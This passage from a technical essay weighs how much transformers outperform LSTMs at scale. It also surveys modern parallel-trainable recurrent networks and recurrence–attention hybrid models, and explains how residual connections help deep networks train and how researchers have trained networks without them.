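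The gain from correcting this depends on scale, even though the architecture stays the same. By the same formula, the gain is about 2.6x at 10^16 FLOP, falls to almost nothing around 10^19, where the two rules nearly agree, and rises again as they diverge. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 3.7x for 2023 compute budgets. Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300, the figure implied by the fitted curves.

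Including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, taken from the literature, and about 1.3 for the smaller refinements brings the total to 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated a total of about 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, with a factor of only about 7 for the transformer.

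The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gave a higher total for the same period, 6,930, and credited 91% of the progress up to 2025 to the two scale-dependent changes. Their ICML 2026 abstract still gives 6,930.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

The largest transformer run used about 2×10^17 FLOP by the usual approximation, so estimating transformer performance at 10^22 FLOP means extending the curve by a factor of more than 50,000. There is some precedent. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But that prediction covered a single architecture, trained with a recipe designed to scale predictably.

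The LSTM curve has to extend much further than the transformer curve, to the compute at which an LSTM would match the transformer. This is 352 times the transformer's 10^22 FLOP, and tens of millions of times the compute of the largest LSTM run. No one has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

To test how sensitive the total is to the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but much of that range comes from curves that no longer fit the measured losses. The statistical error on the LSTM exponent is only 0.001, but it measures only how closely the points follow the fitted line, and a better LSTM could follow a different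 line. If the exponents for text had the same ratio as those Droppo and Elibol found for speech, the total would be a few hundred.

A better LSTM may well exist, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. They also describe how training settings can distort results. Transformers trained with plain gradient descent did very badly on batches of more than 128 sequences, but with smaller batches and high momentum they were only 1.67 times less efficient than with AdamW. Similarly, Hestness and colleagues had to raise the batch size and learning rate to stop recurrent networks' results from drifting away from the power law on larger datasets.

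Another concern is that most of the largest LSTM's parameters are in its vocabulary table. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the table has about 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent layer has about 1.2 million, whereas the largest transformer has about 16 million in its attention and feed-forward layers. Much of the LSTM scaling that the experiment measures is therefore the effect of widening a vocabulary table attached to a very small recurrent network.

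Gundlach and colleagues also tested a two-layer LSTM, which was worse at every size and had a lower exponent, so one layer seems to be the right choice at these sizes. However, Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs worked best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, so a much wider LSTM should also be much deeper. Extending the one-layer curve to 2023 compute budgets therefore assumes a design that would be a poor choice at that scale.

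The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues predict that an LSTM needs about 30 times as much compute as a transformer at 2.4×10^18 operations, the compute used in the quasi-LSTM's longest run. The quasi-LSTM needed about twice as much. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different text and Stanić and colleagues chose their models to make the best use of time, not operations. Even so, a difference this large suggests that much of the gap comes from using a single bare LSTM layer without the surrounding parts of a transformer, rather than from recurrence itself.

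The experiment used passages of 128 tokens, which favours the LSTM. LSTMs use context fairly well at that length, so the experiment doesn't show most of the transformer's advantage on long texts. The gap would probably have been wider at every compute budget with passages of several thousand tokens.

In both speech and text experiments, run by different groups with different LSTMs, the transformer improved faster with compute. Its advantage over the plain LSTM of 2017 therefore probably grows with compute rather than staying a fixed factor. The size of that advantage is less certain, because the factor of 352 could easily be ten times too high or too low. That factor also does not apply to recurrent networks in general.

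### Progress depends on the starting point

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that all use mixture-of-experts and differ only in compute. With the fitted exponents and compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, their compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM rises by about 70% a year, even though no new algorithm is introduced. Their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

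The 70% describes how quickly LSTMs would have fallen behind, not how much next year's research will improve on this year's models.

Using the first version's numbers, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute budgets grew over that period, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months rather than about every 7, and nearly all of the gain still comes from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers.

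The gain from mixture-of-experts may also grow with compute, rather than staying at a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites later studies that estimate a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, each growing with compute. The estimates differ in size, but if the gain does grow, the series of models in the example would also improve steadily relative to an ordinary transformer, again without any new idea.

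## Recurrent networks rebuilt to compete with transformers

By 2025, researchers had trained recurrent networks with seven billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size. The transformer would be one workable design among several if such networks could also do everything else attention does with similar compute. But they are still much worse at finding exact details in long documents, and the largest models built mainly from recurrent layers keep some attention layers.

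### Linear recurrence and the parallel scan

Newer recurrent networks mostly avoid the LSTM's step-by-step training by making each state a linear function of the one before:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Aₜ and bₜ depend on the current token but not on the state, so a chip can calculate them for every token at once. Two consecutive steps then collapse into a single step of the same form:

hₜ = (AₜAₜ₋₁)hₜ₋₂ + (Aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

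A chip can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. The parallel scan, an algorithm from the 1980s, uses this to compute every intermediate state for a text of L tokens in about log₂ L rounds. For 2,048 tokens, that is 11 rounds instead of 2,048 consecutive steps. This doesn't work for an ordinary LSTM, because its steps are nonlinear and can't be merged this way.

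Multiplying two full matrices for a state of d numbers takes about d³ multiplications, which would cancel the saving. Most designs therefore use a diagonal Aₜ, which multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Its factors lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token, so they work much like a forget gate. The network as a whole is still nonlinear because it applies nonlinear functions between recurrent layers.

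Many of these networks also store a matrix instead of a list. Each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v, as in attention, and the network updates and reads its state like this:

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

yₜ = Hₜᵀqₜ

The term kₜvₜᵀ is a table of the products of each number in the key with each number in the value. A key and a value of 64 numbers each fill a state of 4,096 numbers, so the state can be large without a matching increase in parameters. If the forget gate fₜ stays at 1, the output is the sum of all past values, each weighted by how well its key matches the current query. Researchers call this linear attention, and it omits the step in standard attention that turns match scores into weights adding up to one.

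xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, has two kinds of cell, which Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare in *M2RNN*. The mLSTM has a matrix state and a linear update. A chip can train it in parallel by splitting the text into chunks and handling each chunk with large matrix multiplications. The sLSTM keeps a nonlinear update and a vector state, and still has to run step by step.

### Training nonlinear cells in parallel

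Researchers at Apple found a way to train nonlinear cells in parallel too. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, treat the states of a whole text as unknowns in a system of equations, one per token:

hₜ = cell(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

They solve the system with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly:

1. Guess every state at once, by applying the cell to each token as if the previous state were zero.
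2. For each token, calculate the error rₜ = cell(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) − hₜ, and the Jacobian Jₜ, a matrix that measures how a small change in the previous state changes the cell's result.
3. Find the corrections δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + rₜ. This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it.
4. Add the corrections to the guesses and return to step 2.

Each pass makes at least one more state correct, working from the start of the text, so L passes are always enough for a text of L tokens. Using all L would be slower than running the cell normally, but Danieli and colleagues needed only three for both cells they tested, an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM). Three passes over 2,048 tokens take about 33 consecutive rounds. The gradient calculation is already linear, so it needs only one scan. Their fastest program ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step processing.

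A full Jacobian would make each scan require far too much computation, so Danieli and colleagues changed the cells. In an ordinary LSTM, every number in the previous output can affect every gate. In ParaLSTM, the matrices that act on the state are diagonal, so each unit's gates depend only on the current token and that unit's own past. The feed-forward layers that follow mix information between units. Danieli and colleagues also merged the input and forget gates, and capped the recurrent weights to prevent overflow on long texts.

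Everything around the cell came from newer designs. Danieli and colleagues took a modern transformer, with its feed-forward layers, residual connections and normalization, and replaced attention with the recurrent cell. From Mamba they added a short convolution, which combines each token with the few before it, and a gate on the cell's output. They trained four sizes of each network on about 20 tokens per parameter, in passages of 2,048 tokens, and measured perplexity:

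| Network | 400M | 1B | 2.9B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 |
| ParaLSTM | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 |
| ParaGRU | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 |

The largest ParaLSTM used about 6×10^21 FLOP by the usual approximation. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small, old-style LSTMs imply that an LSTM needs about a thousand times as much compute as a transformer at that scale, but ParaLSTM needed no more than the transformer did. A training step took 715 milliseconds, compared with 520 for the transformer, a far smaller slowdown than the 38-fold one for a step-by-step LSTM.

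The transformer's last place at 7 billion parameters is somewhat suspect. It beat both nonlinear networks at the two smaller sizes, and Danieli and colleagues note that the recurrent networks trained more smoothly than the baselines. They tried three learning rates and three weight decay settings (weight decay is a penalty on large parameters) for each network, which may not have been enough to find the transformer's best result. The 2,048-token passages also favour the recurrent networks.

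Lower perplexity didn't always mean better answers. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, ParaLSTM scored 57.7% and the transformer 61.5% when given five worked examples each. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, all four networks scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even if better tuning put the transformer ahead again, the gap would be far less than a thousandfold.

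### The xLSTM scaling study

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested a linear recurrence over a much wider range of compute, from 2.8×10^18 to 8.5×10^22 FLOP. They trained 672 models (380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers) with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer at every level of compute.

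These xLSTMs contain only mLSTM cells, alternating with feed-forward layers, so the study provides no evidence about nonlinear recurrence. Their advantage also seems to come from needing less compute to process text, not from using each parameter better. When Beck and colleagues found the best model size for each amount of compute and plotted loss against model size, the xLSTMs and transformers fell close to a single line. For the same compute, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer because it used less of that compute to combine information across tokens.

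The saving therefore depends on the length of the text. In a standard transformer layer of width d, multiplications by parameters take about 24d² operations per token, and attention over T tokens takes about 4Td. The ratio of attention to parameter operations is T/6d, or half that if the program skips comparisons with later tokens. Without skipping, attention over the 8,192-token passages in the main experiments adds a third to the computation in a layer 4,096 units wide and more than doubles it in one 1,024 units wide. The advantage should shrink as models get wider at a fixed text length, and grow as texts get longer. In the experiments, the best transformer for a given amount of computation did become smaller as the passages lengthened, while the size of the best xLSTM hardly changed.

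Beck and colleagues have an interest in the result because they develop xLSTM. Several of them, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company that released the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. They trained both architectures with a recipe derived from that model's. Their transformer followed the 2023 Llama 2 design, with full attention in every layer. A transformer that limits attention in most layers to nearby tokens would have needed less computation on long passages. They measured only loss and speed, and left practical tasks and long-document tests to future work.

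### Retrieval and the size of the state

Loss is a poor guide to retrieval, because few tokens in ordinary text require a model to look up an exact detail from far back. Mishra and colleagues tested retrieval separately by training networks on 100 billion tokens and scoring them on six sets of questions whose answers appear in the text provided. The results below are for mixture-of-experts models with 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of which are active for each token.

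| Network | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 17.65 | 19.4 |
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2 |
| M2RNN | 13.80 | 37.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 42.2 |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet, one layer in eight attention | 13.51 | 51.4 |
| Mamba-2, one layer in eight attention | 13.10 | 55.1 |
| M2RNN, one layer in eight attention | 13.00 | 55.6 |

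The GRU predicted text slightly better than the transformer but scored 20 points lower on retrieval. On one retrieval test, which asks for facts from US Food and Drug Administration documents, the GRU scored 5.2, Mamba-2 33.0 and the transformer 67.0. According to Mishra and colleagues, networks with vector states score about 20 points lower on retrieval than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which are both linear recurrences with matrix states. The gap ranged from 12 to 23 points across their two model sizes.

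They attribute the weakness of older RNNs mainly to small states. Their own design, M2RNN, has a nonlinear recurrence like the older networks but a matrix state like the newer ones. In models of about 410 million parameters, they compared networks with and without the matrix state and the forget gate:

| State | Forget gate | Numbers in state | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | No | 1,360 | 33.45 |
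| Vector | Yes | 1,360 | 26.95 |
| Matrix | No | 86,016 | 26.41 |
| Matrix | Yes | 86,016 | 22.97 |

On this measure the forget gate helped almost as much as the larger state, although Mishra and colleagues call state size the primary driver. But LSTMs and GRUs already had forget gates, so the relevant improvement for them is from 26.95 to 22.97. In another test, Mishra and colleagues varied the size of the matrix state while keeping the parameter count at about 410 million. The average retrieval score rose from 19.8 with the smallest state to 27.1 with the largest.

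A vector state of 86,016 numbers would be impractical, because its full transition matrix would need about 7.4 billion parameters in a single layer.

By this standard, ParaLSTM's memory is tiny. The 7-billion-parameter model has a width of 4,096, so its two state vectors hold 8,192 numbers per layer. A transformer of the same width stores that many per layer for each token. Danieli and colleagues did not test retrieval from real documents, but the GRU's results suggest that ParaLSTM would do badly at it.

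Training cannot remove the limit on copying. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. If two passages leave a network in the same state, the network must continue both the same way, so it can reproduce at most 2^b passages correctly. There are Vⁿ possible passages of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, so the state needs at least n log₂ V bits to copy all of them. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens and takes fewer bits, but the requirement still grows with length. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Jelassi and colleagues (2024) on this copying problem and Arora and colleagues on the related problem with recall.

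A linear-attention network can fail to recall a value well before its state runs out of bits. It stores many key–value pairs in one matrix, so when a query exactly matches one key, the network returns that key's value plus a share of every other value whose key overlaps with it. This interference disappears for every stored key only if all the keys are perpendicular to one another, which is possible for at most 64 keys if each key has 64 numbers. Standard attention stores each key separately and weights the matches exponentially, so the best match can dominate.

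Gated DeltaNet reduces the interference by erasing part of what the state holds under a key before writing a new value there. All of these networks can easily recall small sets of pairs. On an artificial recall test from Arora and colleagues (2023), single-layer versions of ParaLSTM, ParaGRU, Mamba2 and a transformer all scored 100%.

### Tasks that favour recurrence

Recurrent networks are better at tasks that require keeping a running result. Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups and asks for the final order. A recurrent network can store the current order and revise it after each move. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of consecutive calculations however many moves there are. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem in one pass for sequences of every length. A transformer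 can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which makes it recurrent in effect.

*Parallel Recursive LSTM* (Gaudreault and Mao, 2026) reports results for several simpler tasks, using baselines from a 2023 study. The networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. The LSTM scored 100% at judging whether the number of ones in a string was even or odd, while the transformer scored 52%, about the same as guessing. The LSTM also scored 100% at following movements around a loop, compared with 62% for the transformer. Theory does not rule out a transformer that solves the even-or-odd task in one pass, so the problem was that the transformer did not learn it.

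Linear recurrences lost some of this ability when their designers made them easy to train. A network can track whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s by multiplying a stored number by −1 at each 1, but Mamba's factors lie between 0 and 1, so they can never change the number's sign. In Danieli and colleagues' single-layer test, Mamba2 scored 51%, while ParaLSTM scored 100% even with diagonal matrices.

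Allowing negative factors helps in theory, but Mishra and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet with negative factors still failed to learn to track rearrangements of three objects. The GRU and M2RNN, trained on sequences of 128 moves, were at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of up to 512. Mishra and colleagues also argue that ParaRNN's diagonal matrices give up much of the expressive power that makes nonlinear recurrence worthwhile.

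### Large models that mix recurrence and attention

Because the two kinds of layer have different weaknesses, several developers now combine them. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes how several such models arrange their layers, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the layers of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Approximate ratio |
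|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | 36 | 12 | 3:1 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 45 | 15 | 3:1 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 | 3:1 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 | 3:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 | 4:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 | 5:1 |
| Ling 2.5, about 1 trillion | | | 7:1 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 of K3's recurrent layers and changes the type of attention in the other 24. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it 55 in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A model with attention in only about a quarter of its layers can therefore perform nearly as well as the leading models.

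Developers add recurrent layers largely to save memory and time on long texts. A transformer stores keys and values in a KV cache, which grows with the text. Each head in Kimi K3's recurrent layers instead keeps a single 128×128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would need more memory than that matrix after 64 tokens. According to a summary of *Kimi Linear*, its model performs better than full attention, with a 75% smaller cache and six times faster text generation at a million tokens.

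Hybrid models keep some attention layers for retrieval. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) describes precise lookup by content as hard to compress into a fixed-size state. Experiments by Mishra and colleagues support this. Converting one layer in eight to attention raised Mamba-2's average retrieval score from 41.8 to 55.1. The all-attention transformer scored well below that, at 45.5, so good retrieval does not require attention in every layer. However, an oddly weak result on one of the six question sets lowered the transformer's average.

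Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran the most careful large comparison. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in their 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5, and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. The replaced layers attended only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the full-attention layers stayed in place, so the experiment shows that recurrence can beat short-range attention.

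On a test of retrieval from 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When extended to long texts by the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9, so more than half of its lead came from a different extension method. After the main training stage, the hybrid was slightly worse than Olmo 3 at writing code, though further training reversed this.

Hybrids may also be able to do things that neither kind of layer can do alone. Merrill and colleagues prove this for some problems related to running code. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes retrieval in which recurrent layers build the query that attention layers use. Mishra and colleagues found that replacing a single Gated DeltaNet layer with M2RNN in their larger hybrid lowered its perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by no more than 6%.

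Some recent large models are not hybrids. *Qwen3.5*, an article on Hugging Face, notes that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use a compressed form of attention, and that GLM-5's version also skips most earlier tokens. There is more than one way to make attention more efficient, but all of these models still use it.

### How much of the LSTM survived

The rebuilt networks differ from the LSTMs of 2017 in more than the way they train.

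| | LSTM tested by Gundlach and colleagues | ParaLSTM | mLSTM in the scaling study |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Vector | Vector | Matrix |
| Gates depend on | Token and the whole previous output | Token and the unit's own past | Token only |
| Training over a text | Step by step | Parallel, with Newton's method | Parallel, in chunks |
| Feed-forward layers between cells | No | Yes | Yes |

ParaLSTM is closer to the original LSTM, and its results are good evidence that gated, nonlinear recurrence was not what made LSTM language models scale badly. The GRU in Mishra and colleagues' experiments supports this, since it matched a transformer's perplexity without ParaRNN's diagonal matrices. Both cells, like Stanić and colleagues' quasi-LSTM, were used inside a transformer's framework, which strengthens the case that much of the gap projected for the plain LSTM comes from the components around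 the recurrent cell. Nobody has removed those components from ParaLSTM one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter most.

These results don't show that a bigger LSTM would have worked in 2017. ParaLSTM benefited from the AdamW optimizer, carefully chosen learning rates, the Chinchilla rule, and custom programs for recent graphics chips. Some of its methods were old, including Newton's method and the parallel scan, and Tao Lei and colleagues had published a recurrent network with a similar diagonal structure by 2018. But years of work on transformers had refined the framework around the cell.

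The mLSTM is even weaker evidence of what researchers could have done without attention, because it borrows the idea of queries, keys and values from attention, and its update rule is closer to linear attention than to the original LSTM.

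## Residual connections and the training of very deep networks

The rebuilt recurrent networks dropped attention but kept the transformer's residual connections, also called skip or shortcut connections. These became popular in image recognition, where researchers had found by 2015 that adding layers to a network could raise its error even on its training images.

Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network would do well on its training images and badly on new ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, called it the degradation problem and argued that training itself was failing. Suppose we take a trained 18-layer network and add 16 layers that just copy their input. The resulting 34-layer network gives the same answers, so the best possible 34-layer network must be at least as good as the 18-layer one. Gradient descent did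 not find this solution or one as good.

A layer with a residual connection outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F is the function it learns, so it can copy its input by setting F to zero. He and colleagues compared networks with and without residual connections on ImageNet, a dataset with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Residual connections added no parameters and almost no computation.

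| Error on validation images | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network (ResNet) | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer networks use twice as many operations per image as the 18-layer ones. Without residual connections, the 34-layer networks did worse despite the extra compute, and training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem. At 18 layers, residual connections sped up early training but hardly changed the final error.

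The difference was much larger on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, compared with 6.43% for a ResNet of the same depth.

Compute can also go toward making a network wider, and plain networks could still improve this way, though not by getting much deeper. PReLU-net, a wide network without residual connections that the same four researchers had published earlier in 2015, had an ImageNet error of 24.27%. That was lower than the 34-layer ResNet's error but higher than the 152-layer ResNet's 21.43%.

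### How the addition changes the gradient

In a plain network, each layer multiplies the gradient passing back through it by the layer's Jacobian, J, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. A residual layer outputs x + F(x), so it multiplies the gradient by I + J, where J is the Jacobian of F and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the gradient unchanged. Backpropagation through the whole network multiplies the gradient by the product of these terms.

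The simplest account of the benefit is that the plain product vanishes. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that this caused the degradation they saw, because their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales values using their mean and variance across a batch, and their gradients had a healthy size. But a gradient can have a healthy size overall and still have lost most of its information. Suppose that each layer's Jacobian multiplies one direction of the gradient by 0.1 and another by 0.05:

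| | First direction | Second direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 plain layers | 10^−30 | 9×10^−40 | 1 billion |
| 30 residual layers | 1.1^30 ≈ 17 | 1.05^30 ≈ 4.3 | 4 |

Rescaling the whole gradient can make up for the factor of 10^−30, but the ratio stays at a billion, so the network learns almost nothing from the second direction. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains the benefit of residual connections in transformers in much the same way. Adding the identity matrix I moves the smallest factors away from zero and closer to the largest.

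The example works only because J is small. If J were 0.8 in some direction, 30 residual layers would multiply the gradient by about 45 million. In ResNets, normalization keeps each layer's contribution at a similar size while the running sum grows, so later layers change the sum proportionally less. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis by De and Smith in which the relative contribution of the i-th residual block shrinks as 1/i.

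Residual connections alone may not be enough to prevent degradation. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 without residual connections and by 1.51 with them. The deepest plain network also needed a learning rate ten times lower than the others, so its higher loss after a fixed amount of training may partly reflect slower learning.

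### Highway networks

Seven months before the ResNet paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, reported training networks with hundreds of layers by ordinary gradient descent. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the formula for a highway layer as

y = H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x)

H is the layer's usual computation, and T and C are learned gates that set how much of the new result and how much of the old input to pass on. The full paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), credits the LSTM as the inspiration. The formula is almost the same as the LSTM's memory update, with layers in place of time steps. A ResNet layer is the special case in which both gates stay at 1.

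Kaiming He and colleagues objected that the gates in a highway network can close and block the direct path, and that nobody had shown highway networks gaining accuracy beyond 100 layers. The gates also add parameters. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer highway network with 1.25 million parameters had an error of 8.80%, while a 32-layer ResNet with 0.46 million parameters had an error of 7.51%. A 19-layer highway network did about as well as that ResNet, at 7.54%, but had 2.3 million parameters.

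### Deep convolutional networks without the direct path

A network without residual connections can train if its random starting parameters preserve the signal. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) started each filter with an orthogonal matrix at its centre and zeros everywhere else. An orthogonal matrix rotates a list of numbers without stretching or shrinking it, so every factor in the gradient's product starts close to 1. This let them train convolutional networks with 10,000 layers without residual connections or normalization.

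The 10,000-layer networks reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 82% on CIFAR-10. A 50-layer version that processed images at higher resolution reached 89.9%, compared with 93% for a 56-layer ResNet, although Xiao and colleagues didn't use common training techniques such as lowering the learning rate over time. The number of passes through the data needed for training didn't depend on depth, but each pass took about eight times as much compute with 10,000 layers as with 1,250.

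Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. They took this as a sign that residual connections and batch normalization make training easier and also help define a better kind of model. But CIFAR-10 is a poor test of that idea, because a ResNet with 1,202 layers also had a higher test error on it than one with 110, despite a training error below 0.1%.

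Martens and colleagues instead changed the activation functions, the nonlinear part of each layer, in a method they call deep kernel shaping. The method tracks how similar the network's internal values are for two different inputs. Each layer of a deep plain network distorts this similarity a little, and the distortions compound until nearly every pair of inputs looks equally similar, so the output contains almost no information about how the inputs differed.

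Deep kernel shaping shifts and rescales the input and output of each activation function to limit the network's total distortion. One measure of distortion is the slope of the function relating how similar two inputs to a layer are to how similar its outputs are, evaluated for nearly identical inputs. The slopes of successive layers multiply, so the cap of 1.5 that Martens and colleagues set for the whole network allows about 1.004 per layer in a simple 100-layer stack. A layer with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, followed by layer normalization has a slope of about 1.47, so 20 such layers have a combined slope of about 2,100. This is one reason normalization alone does not make very deep networks easy to train.

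On ImageNet, a 101-layer network with reshaped activations but no residual connections or batch normalization trained in as few steps as a standard ResNet. It needed an optimizer that also estimates the curvature of the loss, though, such as Shampoo or K-FAC. It trained more slowly with ordinary gradient descent, and K-FAC without the reshaped activations wasn't enough either. With both in place, adding residual connections made no difference to training speed for most activation functions, which is good evidence that reshaped activations and residual connections do the same job.

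The comparison is in steps, so it excludes K-FAC's extra computation per step. The plain networks also overfitted more and had lower test accuracy. In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) later adapted the method to ReLU-like activations and reached accuracy competitive with ResNets of the same width and depth.

### Transformers without residual connections

Attention makes residual connections harder to replace. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) found in *Always Skip Attention* that attention layers in vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, fail to train without residual connections. Other parts of the network still perform well without them, though not as well as with them.

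Residual connections matter in attention networks mainly because attention averages values across tokens. Suppose two tokens each give a weight of 0.75 to themselves and 0.25 to each other. Every layer then halves the difference between them, and after 36 layers less than a ten-billionth of it remains. Researchers call this rank collapse. A residual connection counteracts it by carrying each token's own values forward.

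In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) removed the residual connections from a 36-block transformer but kept normalization, and its training loss stuck at about 7.5. Their best remedy sets the starting attention weights with fixed biases, chosen so that tokens remain distinguishable after all the layers. With this remedy and the ordinary Adam optimizer, a 32-block language model without residual connections or normalization matched a standard transformer's training loss after about five times as many steps.

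They also trained deeper versions on WikiText-103 and measured the training loss:

| Training steps | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

The 72-block model started behind the 36-block one and finished ahead, so extra depth eventually helped. But each of its training steps takes about twice the compute, so the shallower model may still have been better at equal compute.

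Removing only some of the residual connections does less harm. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) removed those around the attention layers and recovered the lost training speed by limiting how far two of the parameter matrices in each layer could move from their starting values.

In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji and colleagues changed only the starting parameters, so that at first each token attends mostly to itself and the matrices that process its values are orthogonal. Each attention layer therefore starts out doing little more than rotating each token. This reproduces much of what a residual connection does, but only at the start of training. Vision transformers with these starting parameters trained as fast as standard ones and reached similar accuracy, provided they used a second-order optimizer, which takes some account of the loss's curvature.

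*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam et al., 2026) offers an explanation for the special optimizer. In a simplified analysis, an Adam-like update pushes a matrix away from orthogonality by an amount that grows with the square root of its width, while the drift from an update resembling the paper's second-order optimizers does not grow with width. A residual connection doesn't need a special optimizer to preserve it, because training can't remove it.

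They also report that the method in *Cutting the Skip* works poorly beyond about 12 layers. To train 24-layer language models, they added a second-order optimizer called KL Shampoo and scaled down the attention match scores in deeper layers, which spreads the attention weights there more evenly. Averaged over eight question-answering tests, the model without residual connections scored 43.5%, while a residual model with the same optimizer scored 45.2%. Guessing would score about 35%, so removing the residual connections lost roughly a sixth of the residual model's gain over chance. The model without them ran at 1.70 training steps per second, compared with 4.77 for a residual model trained with AdamW. Switching to Muon, an optimizer which needs less computation, raised the speed to 4.60 but gave a higher final loss.

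The plain model did have one advantage, which was that its internal values were easier to store in few bits. Residual connections make this harder because they let extreme values persist from layer to layer. With 8 bits for both parameters and internal values, the plain model scored 42.9% and the residual model 40.2%. With 6 bits for the internal values, the scores fell to 41.4% and 34.8%. This comparison used simple rounding, and standard methods for handling extreme values might narrow the gap.

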